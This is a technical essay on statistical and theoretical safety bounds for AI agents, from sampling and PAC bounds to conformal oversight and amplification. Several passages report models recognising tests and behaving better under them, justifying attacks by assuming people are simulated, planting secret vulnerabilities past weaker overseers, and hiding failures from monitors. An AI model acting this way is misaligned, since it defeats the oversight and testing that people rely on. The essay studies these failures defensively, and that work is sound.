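*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier methods for rare events, including ARC's, give estimates without guaranteeing their accuracy. The paper's own method gives a bound with no chance of error, but it is a lower bound on the probability of harm.

The method treats all the responses a model might write to one fixed prompt as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The program uses the model's internal activity to pick branches that seem likely to become harmful, follows them, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. If it picks branches poorly, it finds fewer harmful responses, but the sum can never exceed the true probability of a harmful response.

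One experiment prompted Llama 3.2, a model with three billion parameters, for the ingredients of an explosive, and counted a response as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. Ordinary sampling and a tree search could each generate 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful response, so its Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of one ran from 0 to 5.2%. The tree search proved that the probability was at least one in 2.4 million. It also found an unlikely opening token, "IAA", after which the model answered the question, and which ordinary sampling would probably never have found.

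The upper limit of 5.2% makes sampling look worse than it is, because it corresponds to only about 70 complete responses and a larger sample would lower it. The main contribution is the lower limit, which can refute a claim that the model never answers such a question and supplies examples for further training. But it can't show that a model is safe, since a model that fails half the time also has a failure rate of at least one in 2.4 million. BEAVER, which also adds up the probabilities of possible texts, gives both a lower and an upper limit.

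| Method | What is proved | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | An upper bound with a known chance of error | Rates below about 3/n are out of reach |
| Importance sampling | The estimate is right on average | One experiment may miss the likeliest way to fail |
| Splitting | The estimate is right on average, if the samples come from the model itself | One experiment may return zero |
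| ARC's decomposition | Nothing, unless the two parts are independent | The parts may depend on each other |
| Extrapolation from the tail | Nothing, unless the tail has the assumed shape | A separate kind of failure may not follow the pattern |
| Tree search for harm | A lower bound with no chance of error, for one prompt | The true rate may be much higher |

### Agents that take many steps

A serious failure may take an agent several steps. To steal the customer database, the payments agent might have to find a password, read the records, disguise them and send them out. Testers can test each step separately by setting up the situation in which it would begin. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues did this for dangerous tasks that an AI agent might carry out on its own. On one four-step task, two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at every step.

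Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated what such a record of 40 failed attempts establishes about an agent that can keep trying. They asked how many attempts at individual steps it could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails:

- If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the record covers 169 attempts by an ordinary proof and 185 by a computer-assisted one.
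- If it keeps the steps it has completed, the record covers only 10.

This is because an agent that loses its progress needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps it needs any four successes. When success is rare, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the risk if progress is lost, but multiplies it by about 16 if progress is kept. The gap widens for long campaigns. To show that an agent has at most a one in 10,000 chance of finishing a four-step task within a million attempts, testers need about 1,200 failed attempts if progress is lost, and 16 million if it is kept. The payments company could therefore get a much stronger guarantee from the same tests by making sure the agent can't leave notes for itself in the code.

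Testing the steps separately gives a much tighter bound on the probability of theft because the steps' probabilities multiply. After 40 complete runs without a theft, the company could conclude only that the probability of theft per run is below 9%. From the 40 attempts at separate steps, it can conclude that the probability is below about one in 16,600.

That gain requires the probability of success at each step to stay below the tested level whatever happened in earlier steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and say that the tests do not check it. Suppose that in one deployment out of 100, somebody has left an administrator's password where the agent can find it, and that every step succeeds in that deployment and fails in the others. Each step then succeeds 1% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities for two steps gives one in 10,000, but the true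 probability of completing both is one in 100. If the steps can have a common cause like this, the 40 attempts support no stronger bound than 40 complete runs would. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite work by Højmark and colleagues, who found in 2024 that step-by-step estimates can be lower than the rate at which agents actually finish.

### Agents that recognise tests

Every bound so far assumes that the agent behaves the same in tests as in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

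Suppose the payments agent behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and otherwise exposes records at a rate r. If it suspects a test in a share t of the tests, it passes n of them with probability

(1 − (1 − t)r)ⁿ

If the agent recognises 96% of the tests (t = 0.96), only about 120 of the 3,000 show how it behaves when it thinks the work is real. The bound on r is then about 3/120, or 2.5%, instead of 0.1%. If the agent recognises every test, t is 1 and the formula gives a clean record a probability of 1, whatever the values of n and r. Even three billion clean tests would then be as consistent with an r of 50% as with an r of zero.

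The 96% figure alone does not show that this is happening. A model can consider that it might be in a test and behave the same anyway. A model that is just as suspicious during real work would behave just as well then. The bound fails only if the model can tell tests from real use and acts on the difference.

Some evidence suggests that recent models behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed models in an environment that tempts them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the numbers come from a single, rather artificial environment.

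Anthropic's own audit linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse. Without that information, nobody can correct the failure rate for test awareness.

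Believing that a situation is simulated can make a model behave better or worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often justified attacks on real people by reasoning, without good grounds, that they were simulated. A model that reasons this way may behave worse in tests than in use. But Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Because a model may also behave better in tests than in use, a long record without failures is much weaker evidence of safety than the number of tests suggests.

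A clean record also depends on how reliably the scoring detects failures. UK AISI improved its monitor for cheating several times and still treats the number of attempts it detected as a lower bound, because the monitor may miss some. If the payments company's tests recognise only 80% of exposures, its bound rises slightly, from 0.1% to 0.125%. But if the agent hides its exposures so well that the tests recognise none, no number of tests can bound the exposure rate.

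One remedy is to sample real work instead of staging tests. The company could pick changes at random after the agent submits them, then examine them thoroughly before they go live. The agent can't behave better just in the changes that will be examined, because it submits them before the company picks. At 1,300 changes a week, the company could examine 3,000 in a little over two weeks. This gives a valid bound for the changes submitted during that time, if the examiners can recognise an exposure. An agent waiting for a particular date or customer before misbehaving would still pass.

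### Statistical bounds under the three tests

Statistical bounds work with finite computing power, and a company can calculate in advance how many tests it needs. But a bound of one in a billion takes too many tests for most agents, and most methods that reach such rates with fewer tests no longer provide a guarantee.

The bound holds under distribution shift only if the shift is limited. If no kind of task becomes more than ten times as common as it was in the tests, the failure rate can't grow more than tenfold, so 0.1% becomes at most 1%. There is no bound for a kind of task that the tests could never have included. Small changes to the system can also raise the failure rate. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, a model gave no harmful responses to a prompt at one setting of the randomness in its output, and four at a higher setting.

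The bound doesn't hold against an attacker, because an attacker doesn't draw tasks from the company's distribution. If the agent fails on the 0.1% of tasks that contain a certain phrase, an attacker who discovers the phrase succeeds every time. Even if the failures are independent of one another, an attacker who submits 3,000 ordinary tickets to an agent that fails on 0.1% of tasks has a 95% chance of getting it to expose a record.

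## PAC bounds and conformal calibration

The rule of three applies to an agent that the company fixed before testing it. Training instead uses data to choose one rule out of an enormous number. A rule chosen for doing well on some examples may do worse on new ones, and learning theory puts a limit on how much worse.

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound guarantees, with confidence 1−δ, that a learned rule has an error rate of at most ε on new cases from the same distribution as its training examples. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. Nazeri and colleagues also call their Clopper-Pearson intervals PAC bounds, although these intervals concern one fixed model and involve no learning.

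### Counting the rules

Suppose the payments company trains an AI reviewer, a rule that labels each change safe or unsafe. Let H be the set of rules that training could produce and |H| their number. If the chosen rule labels all n training examples correctly, a bound follows in three steps:

- A rule that errs on more than a share ε of cases labels n independent examples correctly with probability less than (1−ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
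- There are at most |H| such bad rules, so the chance that any of them gets every example right is at most |H| × e^(−εn).
- This chance is at most δ if n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With that many examples, it doesn't matter how training picks among the rules that fit, because with confidence 1−δ none of them is bad.

For a single rule, ln|H| is zero and the formula reduces to the rule of three. If the company tests 20 versions of its agent and wants to release whichever passes, ln 20 is about 3, so it needs 6,000 clean tests of each version instead of 3,000 to get the same 0.1% bound.

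The number of examples needed grows slowly with the number of possible rules. A reviewer with 100 yes-or-no settings could follow any of 2¹⁰⁰ rules, a 31-digit number. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives (69.3 + 3.0)/0.01, or about 7,200 examples, compared with about 300 for a single rule.

A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 16 billion bits, so ln|H| is about 11 billion and the same calculation gives 1.1 trillion examples. At 1,300 changes a week, the company would need 16 million years to collect them. With fewer than 11 billion examples, the formula gives an upper limit on the error rate that is above 100%, which researchers call a vacuous bound because it is true of any rule.

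A rule that makes some mistakes in training needs a different formula. With confidence 1−δ, its true error rate exceeds its training error rate by at most

√((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

This is more demanding. For 2¹⁰⁰ rules, getting the difference down to one percentage point takes about 360,000 examples.

### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

Large networks often do well on new cases after far fewer examples than these formulas require. The formulas require so many because they treat every setting of the parameters alike. A PAC-Bayes bound instead uses a prior, a set of weights chosen before seeing the data, with one weight for each rule and a total of no more than 1. The bound then replaces ln|H| with ln(1/weight) for the rule that training selects. A badly chosen prior loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

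Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, applied PAC bounds to prompts instead of parameters. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model classify online comments as hate speech or not, and searched automatically for a good prompt. The prior for each prompt was the probability that a language model would write it, given a sentence about the task. A search for accuracy alone found a long prompt that listed race, religion and other characteristics. It had an error rate of 8.7% on the training examples and 14.1% on new ones. A search for the best bound found "Is this hate speech?", which had an error rate of 13.1% on the training examples and 11.2% on new ones.

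The short prompt has a much higher prior probability, so its bound is tighter. With 90% confidence, its error rate is at most 46.8%, while the long prompt's bound on the same 160 examples is 95%. A bound of 46.8% has little practical use, since guessing would give an error rate of 50%, but it comes from very few examples, and the prompt with the lower bound also did better on new comments.

Compression bounds use a prior that favours short descriptions. A rule that can be written down in C bits has a prior weight of 2^(−C), so ln(1/weight) is about 0.69 × C. The bound therefore depends on the size of the compressed file, however many parameters the network has. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) used this to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds on how well language models predict the next token. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on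 Larger Language Models* (2024) reported that those bounds worked only for heavily compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text, and extended the bounds to models with up to 70 billion parameters. It also found looser bounds for the chat versions of the LLaMA models, because training for dialogue had made them worse at predicting the next token. A bound on next-token prediction is therefore little evidence of whether a model is safe to use, and it can get worse when developers make the model more useful.

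Since July 2026, bounds have also covered how often a model solves tasks. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied models trained by trial and error on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. The base model exists before this training, so only the bits that describe the change to it count towards the bound. They first trained a large, unrestricted change, then trained a second copy of the model to imitate the result using a change described by very few numbers, sometimes only one, and rounded those numbers. On average across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, this made the change almost 15,000 times as compressible. The models kept 84–97% of the performance, and the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy.

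The compression is necessary because the theorem's guarantee weakens as the change takes more bits to encode. Suppose there are 10,000 training problems and the model answers each one 100 times. If the change takes 100 bits, the guaranteed accuracy is about seven percentage points below the measured accuracy. If it takes 16 million bits, the gap is about 2,600 points, so the bound guarantees nothing.

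These bounds are still about competence, not safety. The same theorem would cover a reward for never exposing a customer record, if a program could check every change for exposures. With a 100-bit change and no failures in training, the finite-class formula requires about 72,000 examples for an ε of 0.1%. That is feasible, but a company that only wants a bound for one finished agent can get the same one from 3,000 fresh tests. PAC-Bayes bounds are more useful for explaining why training works, or when no data can be spared for testing.

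### Aligned-PAC

All these bounds assume the specification is correct. An AI reviewer can be 99% accurate on labels that miss what the company cares about. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose treating specification, too, as a problem of generalising from a sample. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, samples requirements as well as cases. Each requirement has three parts: a loss function that scores failures, a distribution of cases on which to measure them, and the highest acceptable average loss.

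Their main example is a self-driving car. One requirement might be to imitate human drivers well enough on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in dangerous situations. If a developer minimises a single average loss, slightly better positioning on wide roads can outweigh worse reactions to rare hazards. Separate thresholds prevent this, because exceeding one requirement does not make up for failing another. For the payments agent, one requirement might cover card numbers in logs when the agent edits the refund code, and another might cover tickets that contain hidden instructions.

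The developer draws requirements at random from a distribution, then draws cases for each requirement. The goal is a system that violates only a small share of all requirements in that distribution, including those the developer never drew.

The most usable guarantee applies to a system that is already fixed. The evaluator draws 2 ln(1/δ)/ε new requirements, tests the system on ln 2/(2γ²) cases for each, and accepts it only if it meets every threshold. If the system violates more than a share ε of all requirements by more than a margin γ, the evaluator accepts it with probability at most δ. The cases for each requirement are just enough to catch such a violation at least half the time, which is sufficient because the evaluator tests many requirements.

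For an ε of 1%, a δ of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, the evaluator needs 600 requirements with 3,466 cases each, or about 2.1 million tests. That margin is too coarse for an agent that should fail in at most 0.1% of its changes, and a margin of 0.1 points takes 100 times as many tests. The company needs far fewer tests if every threshold is zero, as in "never expose a record". By the reasoning behind the rule of three, about 700 cases per requirement then give a 50% chance of catching a failure rate of 0.1%, for a total of about 420,000 tests.

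The guarantee for training is weaker. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a method that trains a series of models, each time giving more weight to the requirements that earlier models violated, and then picks one of the models at random for each use. They prove that this mixture meets every training requirement on average, assuming that some single model could meet them all by a margin and that training always finds a nearly optimal model for any weighting. The proof doesn't cover requirements outside the training set, and they leave open how many training requirements a developer would need to extend the guarantee to those.

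They also leave open where the distribution of requirements should come from. Tasks have a natural distribution, the tickets that people actually write, but we can't draw 600 human intentions at random in the same way. Someone has to write a generator of requirements, and the guarantee covers only the requirements it can produce. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest using an AI agent for this and warn that it may have the same blind spots as the system it is meant to check. The guarantee also depends on how much weight each requirement gets. If "never publish the whole database" is one requirement in a thousand, an agent can violate it and still be within an ε of 1%.

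### Seldonian algorithms

A developer can also build the safety test into the learning algorithm. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) is an early account of Seldonian algorithms, which work as follows:

1. The user defines unsafe behaviour and chooses δ.
2. The algorithm splits the data in two and trains a candidate on the first part.
3. It uses the second part to calculate an upper limit, at confidence 1−δ, on how unsafe the candidate is.
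4. It returns the candidate if this limit is acceptable, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

The algorithm therefore returns an unsafe candidate with probability at most δ, regardless of how it trained the candidate. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied this to three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. A separate model, trained on people's judgements of which of two responses is more harmful, scored the harm. The guarantee is that the average score stays below a limit, so many harmless responses can offset a few very harmful ones. It doesn't cover errors in the scoring model.

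The result "No Solution Found" is useful because it stops a company from releasing a model just because it has one to release. But the guarantee no longer holds if the company then adjusts the training and retests on the same data, as with the 20 versions of the payments agent.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the model alone and adds alternatives to its answer until the right one is probably among them. Suppose a model predicts the most sensitive kind of customer data that a change can reach: none, names, card numbers or transaction histories. The company wants a list of possibilities that contains the right answer 80% of the time. It can proceed as follows:

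1. It takes nine past changes for which engineers have worked out the right answer. These are the calibration set.
2. It scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Suppose the scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40, 0.62 and 0.90.
3. It multiplies 80% by 10, one more than the number of scores, and takes the score in that position. The eighth score is 0.62.
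4. For a new change, it lists every answer that would score 0.62 or less, which means every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 38%.

If the model gives card numbers 50%, transaction histories 40%, names 7% and none 3%, the list contains card numbers and transaction histories.

The guarantee assumes that the ten changes are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new change's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest eight with 80% probability. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces longer lists. Nine changes can't support a guarantee above 90% unless the list includes all four answers, because a shorter list would require a tenth score. A 95% guarantee takes at least 19 changes.

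The 80% is an average over all changes. If four-fifths of changes only edit web pages and the list is always right for those, it could be wrong for every change to the payment code and still be right 80% of the time.

### Conformal risk control

The company cares more about exposed records than about wrong lists. Conformal risk control applies the same idea to any loss between 0 and 1. Suppose the AI reviewer gives each change a risk score from 0 to 100, and changes below a cut-off go live without human review. The loss is 1 if a change goes live without review and exposes a record, and 0 otherwise. The company wants the highest cut-off that keeps the average loss at most 10%, and it has 19 past changes for calibration.

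*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for accepting a cut-off. The cut-off is acceptable if failures divided by calibration changes is at most 10% after adding one to both counts, which in effect counts the next change as a failure in advance.

| Cut-off | Changes that skip review | Failures among them | (Failures + 1)/20 | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
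| 20 | 6 | 0 | 5% | Yes |
| 40 | 11 | 1 | 10% | Yes |
| 60 | 15 | 2 | 15% | No |

The company chooses 40. For a target of 0.1%, it would need at least 999 calibration changes without a failure, about a third of what the rule of three requires. This guarantee needs fewer changes because it has no δ. It bounds the average failure rate over every calibration set the company might have drawn, so the rate for the set it actually drew may be higher.

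### When conformal control can certify a language model

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) examines when methods of this kind succeed with language models. The models extracted names or data fields from text, answered factual questions and took multiple-choice tests. They could withhold an answer when a confidence score was low. The goal was to keep the error rate among the answers they did give below a set limit, with 90% confidence.

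If a model's ordinary error rate is above the target, it has to withhold a minimum share of its answers, however good the statistics are. Suppose it errs on 24 answers out of 100 and the target is 10%. In the best case, it withholds only wrong answers. Withholding 15 leaves nine errors in 85 answers, or 10.6%, and 16 leaves eight in 84, or 9.5%. The exact minimum share is (μ − α)/(1 − α), where μ is the ordinary error rate and α is the target. This gives 15.6% here, and 35.6% for a smaller model with an error rate of 42%.

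Real confidence scores perform much worse than the best case. Kotte tested 716 combinations of models, datasets, scores and targets, using models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For targets of 20% or less, the best of three statistical methods certified 80 combinations, or 11%. None of the 80 exceeded its target on separate test data. Extracting data fields was easy to certify because the models erred only about 3% of the time. One set of factual questions, with an error rate of 80%, could not be certified at these targets. The models' average confidence was between 74% and 97%, even where most of their answers were wrong.

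This is discouraging for the payments company, which needs certificates most for its difficult changes. A safer agent would help more than a better statistical method, because the minimum depends only on the agent's error rate and the target.

### Corrections for shift

Exchangeability fails when new prompts differ from the calibration set. Kotte calibrated models on one dataset and tested them on another, where they missed a 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. The test was severe because the error rate on the new data was at least 40% in every case.

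One correction is to reweight the calibration set. If changes to the refund code made up 10% of the calibration set but make up 30% of current work, each one should get three times its original weight. With the correct weights, the guarantee holds again, provided that the right answer to any given prompt has not changed. But *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that prompts vary in too many ways for anyone to estimate these weights directly. Its method converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trains a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. Calibration prompts that more closely resemble the new ones get more weight. On a broad test of knowledge, this gave more reliable coverage than the standard method when the subject changed.

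Having to estimate the weights can make promises much harder to certify. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies an operator who promises to answer at least a certain share of new questions and to keep the error rate among those answers below a limit. In 1,024 simulated settings, the method certified both promises in 583 when given the true weights, but in only eight when it used estimated ones. It never certified a false promise. When tested on carrying a certificate over from questions about encyclopedia articles to questions about news, the method refused to certify. The paper also proves that if an operator knows only a limit on how much more common any kind of question can become, no procedure can reliably certify both promises whenever they are achievable, however much data it has.

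A different approach keeps adjusting the threshold during use, making it stricter after each failure and looser after each success. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, combined this with weights for similar past prompts and found that the weights added little. They prove that the adjustment brings the long-run failure rate to the target whatever the weights are. They also give a separate bound for individual prompts under drift, but it contains an unknown constant, so nobody can calculate it for a real system.

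### Conformal decision theory

Lekeufack and colleagues apply continual adjustment to decisions, such as how close a robot may come to pedestrians. Their theory makes no assumption about the distribution of situations, so it allows for an adversary choosing them. It does assume that sufficiently cautious decisions are eventually safe and that someone observes the loss after each decision.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use it to let weaker AI models restrain a stronger one. The stronger agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One of them is a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing. Several overseers also score each action, and the penalty for an action is the total difference between their scores for it and their scores for the baseline. The system then takes the action with the highest value of

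usefulness − λ × penalty

where λ sets how cautious the system is. Suppose the payments agent can rewrite the logging code, with a usefulness of 0.9 and a penalty of 2, or make a minimal fix, which is the baseline and has a usefulness of 0.3. If λ is 0.2, the rewrite scores 0.5 and wins. If λ is 0.4, it scores 0.1 and the minimal fix wins.

After each action, λ changes by η × (loss − α), where η is a step size and α is the target failure rate. With an η of 0.3 and an α of 5%, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, which matches the target rate of one in 20.

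The proof is short. If λ is above some level L, the system always takes the baseline, which by assumption does no harm, so λ falls. It can therefore never rise above L + η. Every harmful action beyond the target rate pushes λ up for good, so there can't be many of them. After t actions, the average loss is at most

α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1)/t

where λ₀ is the starting value. If L is 3 and λ starts at 0, the bound is 8.7% after 300 changes and 5.8% after 1,300.

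Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, and half the time it had secret instructions to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough one. The overseers were ten copies of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, and each saw the patch and four random files.

| Setting | Problems where a vulnerable patch was deployed | Problems solved |
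|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The failure rates match the targets closely, but holding failures to a 5% target means the system keeps only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that the stronger patches could add.

The experimenters also knew immediately which patches contained a vulnerability, whereas a payments company might learn of an exposure weeks later. Overman and Bayati show that a delay of up to D actions adds at most D/t to the bound after t actions. At 1,300 changes a week, a 30-day delay is about 5,600 changes, which could add as much as eight percentage points even after a full year. If nobody ever discovers an exposure, the system counts the change as a success and becomes less cautious.

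Even with perfect feedback, the guarantee limits only the average loss. The loss for one action is at most 1, so publishing the entire customer database once in a year of 67,600 changes raises the average by only 0.0015 percentage points. Rescaling the loss doesn't help. If exposing a million records counts as 1 and exposing one record counts as a millionth, a target of 0.1% permits an average of 1,000 exposed records per change. Starting with a very high λ could prevent any loss at first, but only because the system would take the baseline every time. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well. Their method makes most sense for harms that a company can detect quickly and tolerate more than once.

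### PAC and conformal guarantees under the three tests

Most of these guarantees work with limited computing power, and labelled data is the scarcer resource. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to whatever rule training finds, even if a better one exists, and conformal calibration takes little more than sorting a list. The exception is the Aligned-PAC theorem about training, which assumes nearly optimal training at every round and doesn't count the computation this requires.

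PAC bounds, Seldonian tests and ordinary conformal methods lose their guarantees under distribution shift unless someone knows how the distribution has changed. The payments agent alters the code it will work on next, so even the order of its changes carries information. Conformal decision theory keeps its guarantee, but it responds to a new kind of failure only after it has happened.

PAC bounds cover every rule in the set at once, so they hold even if a malicious supplier chose the rule after seeing the training data. But they don't hold if an attacker chooses the cases, and a capable agent might choose which failures make up the permitted ε. Conformal decision theory allows for hostile situations, but an adversary can exploit its adjustments. If an agent behaves well for months, λ falls, and the overseers' objections to whatever it does next carry less weight.

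## Convergence claims for amplification, debate and Bayesian learners

PAC and conformal methods need labelled data, so someone must be able to tell whether a change exposes a customer record. As AI systems take on harder work, people may lose that ability. A change might run to 100,000 lines, and its effects might depend on dozens of settings, with too many combinations to test. Several proposals for training AI on questions this hard include a theorem about what the training would produce if it ran long enough.

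The asymptotic guarantees that UK AISI works on are theorems of this kind. They assume enough training time, enough network capacity and good enough data from humans. The team wants such guarantees because it thinks that tests on current models may be too weak as evidence about much more capable ones, and that full formal verification may be too hard.

### A limit without a rate

Suppose a theorem shows that an AI reviewer's error rate falls to zero as the number of training steps, n, grows. The theorem would be equally true of three very different reviewers:

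| Error rate after n steps | After a million steps | After a trillion steps | Steps needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | One in a million | One in a trillion | 1,000 |
| 1/√n | 0.1% | One in a million | 1 million |
| 1/ln(n) | 7.2% | 3.6% | About 10⁴³⁴ |

After a trillion steps, the third reviewer would still misjudge about 47 of the payments company's 1,300 changes each week. A reviewer that approves everything until step 10¹⁰⁰ and makes no mistakes after that also has an error rate that converges to zero. If the company knows only the limit, it therefore can't tell how accurate its reviewer is at any finite time.

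Studying convergence can help a company see which training methods to avoid. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate and a former chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that some training algorithms may have no good equilibrium. More training with such an algorithm would only bring the model closer to behaving badly.

### Amplification

Amplification trains a model on questions that its human teacher can't answer alone. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a version that works as follows:

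1. A person receives a hard question, such as whether a large change exposes customer records.
2. The person asks the model an easier question, such as which data the new refund function reads, and the model answers. They repeat this a fixed number of times.
3. The person combines the model's answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give that final answer directly, without the intermediate questions.
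5. The cycle starts again with the improved model as the assistant.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only the questions they could have answered without its help. Once the model has learned those answers, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and the model then learns those answers too. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, which saves most of the human labour.

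One test task shows how ability builds up. The model sees a table that sends each of 64 numbers to another, and must work out where a number ends up after up to 64 moves. It can read a single move from the table. A question about two moves splits into two questions about one move, a question about four moves splits into two about two moves, and six such doublings reach 64 moves.

On five tasks of this kind, amplification was almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers, although nobody gave it the correct answers to the hard questions. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. But a hand-written program split the questions, and the researchers already knew how to split them. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split messy real tasks.

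### HCH and PSPACE

If the training continued to its limit, the model would imitate HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an imaginary tree of people. The person at the top answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on without end. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, specifies that reaching this limit would take infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

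The limit may not be unique. Suppose the person always passes the question on unchanged and repeats whatever the copy answers. A tree in which everyone answers "yes" then fits the definition, and so does one in which everyone answers "no". To avoid this, the person has to split questions into smaller ones until every branch ends with a question someone can answer alone.

Theorists describe the power of HCH with complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. PSPACE includes P and NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger than both.

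*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* proves that amplification reaches PSPACE if the human can solve every problem in P and the model is optimal. The proof takes any program that uses a polynomial amount of memory. The human receives the full contents of the program's memory, carries out one step, and asks a copy of themselves what the program will eventually output from there. Each copy does the same until the program stops, and then each passes the answer back up the chain. Each person does very little work, but a program with only 300 bits of memory can run for up to 2³⁰⁰ steps, so the chain can contain that many people.

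A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, proves that the same idealised setup reaches at least EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE, so the earlier result was only a lower bound.

In the discussion of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, one reader objected that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, as a system at the limit would, so a safety argument about the limit doesn't establish the safety of anything people can build. Another reader replied that it is still useful to know what would happen at the optimum, and that they trust a learning method more if it has a proof of convergence. That is a reasonable way to choose between methods, but the objection is right about guarantees, because a company can't use the PSPACE result to bound the error rate of a model it has trained.

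### A hundred errors in a million answers

The proof also requires every answer in the tree to be right. Suppose a question about a large change takes six levels of splitting, with ten subquestions each time, which makes a million subquestions at the bottom. If the model gets one in ten thousand of these wrong, it will make about a hundred errors, and the chance that it makes none is less than one in 10⁴³.

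Many of these errors may do no harm, because the person above notices them or doesn't rely on the affected answer. In the worst case, one error anywhere makes the final result wrong, and the failure rate is 0.1% after one level, 1% after two, about 10% after three and 63% after four.

Paul Christiano has proposed correcting errors by voting, as engineers do with unreliable computers. Three copies of the model propose answers, discuss them and vote. If each copy independently fails on one in ten thousand questions, at least two will fail on the same question about three times in a hundred million. Over a million questions, the expected number of errors falls from 100 to 0.03.

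But copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions, and if all three always fail together, voting corrects nothing. Voting also requires the copies to recognise a good answer. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't tell which is which, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1%. A malicious copy that is much cleverer than the other two might also persuade them to vote for a bad answer.

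Christiano's larger hope is to turn average-case reliability into worst-case reliability by using the amplified system as a tester. The company would have it search for inputs that make the payments agent expose a record, and retrain the agent on every input it finds. A 10% failure rate would be disastrous in an agent making changes, but it matters much less in a tester, which can try again. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of finding an existing fault, the chance that six attempts all miss it is one in a million.

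However, the attempts may not be independent. No number of attempts will find a cryptographically hidden trigger. Even ordinary faults may get harder to find as the search goes on. If the first takes two seconds to find and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, the fortieth takes about 35,000 years. The agent's users might still run into that fault by accident.

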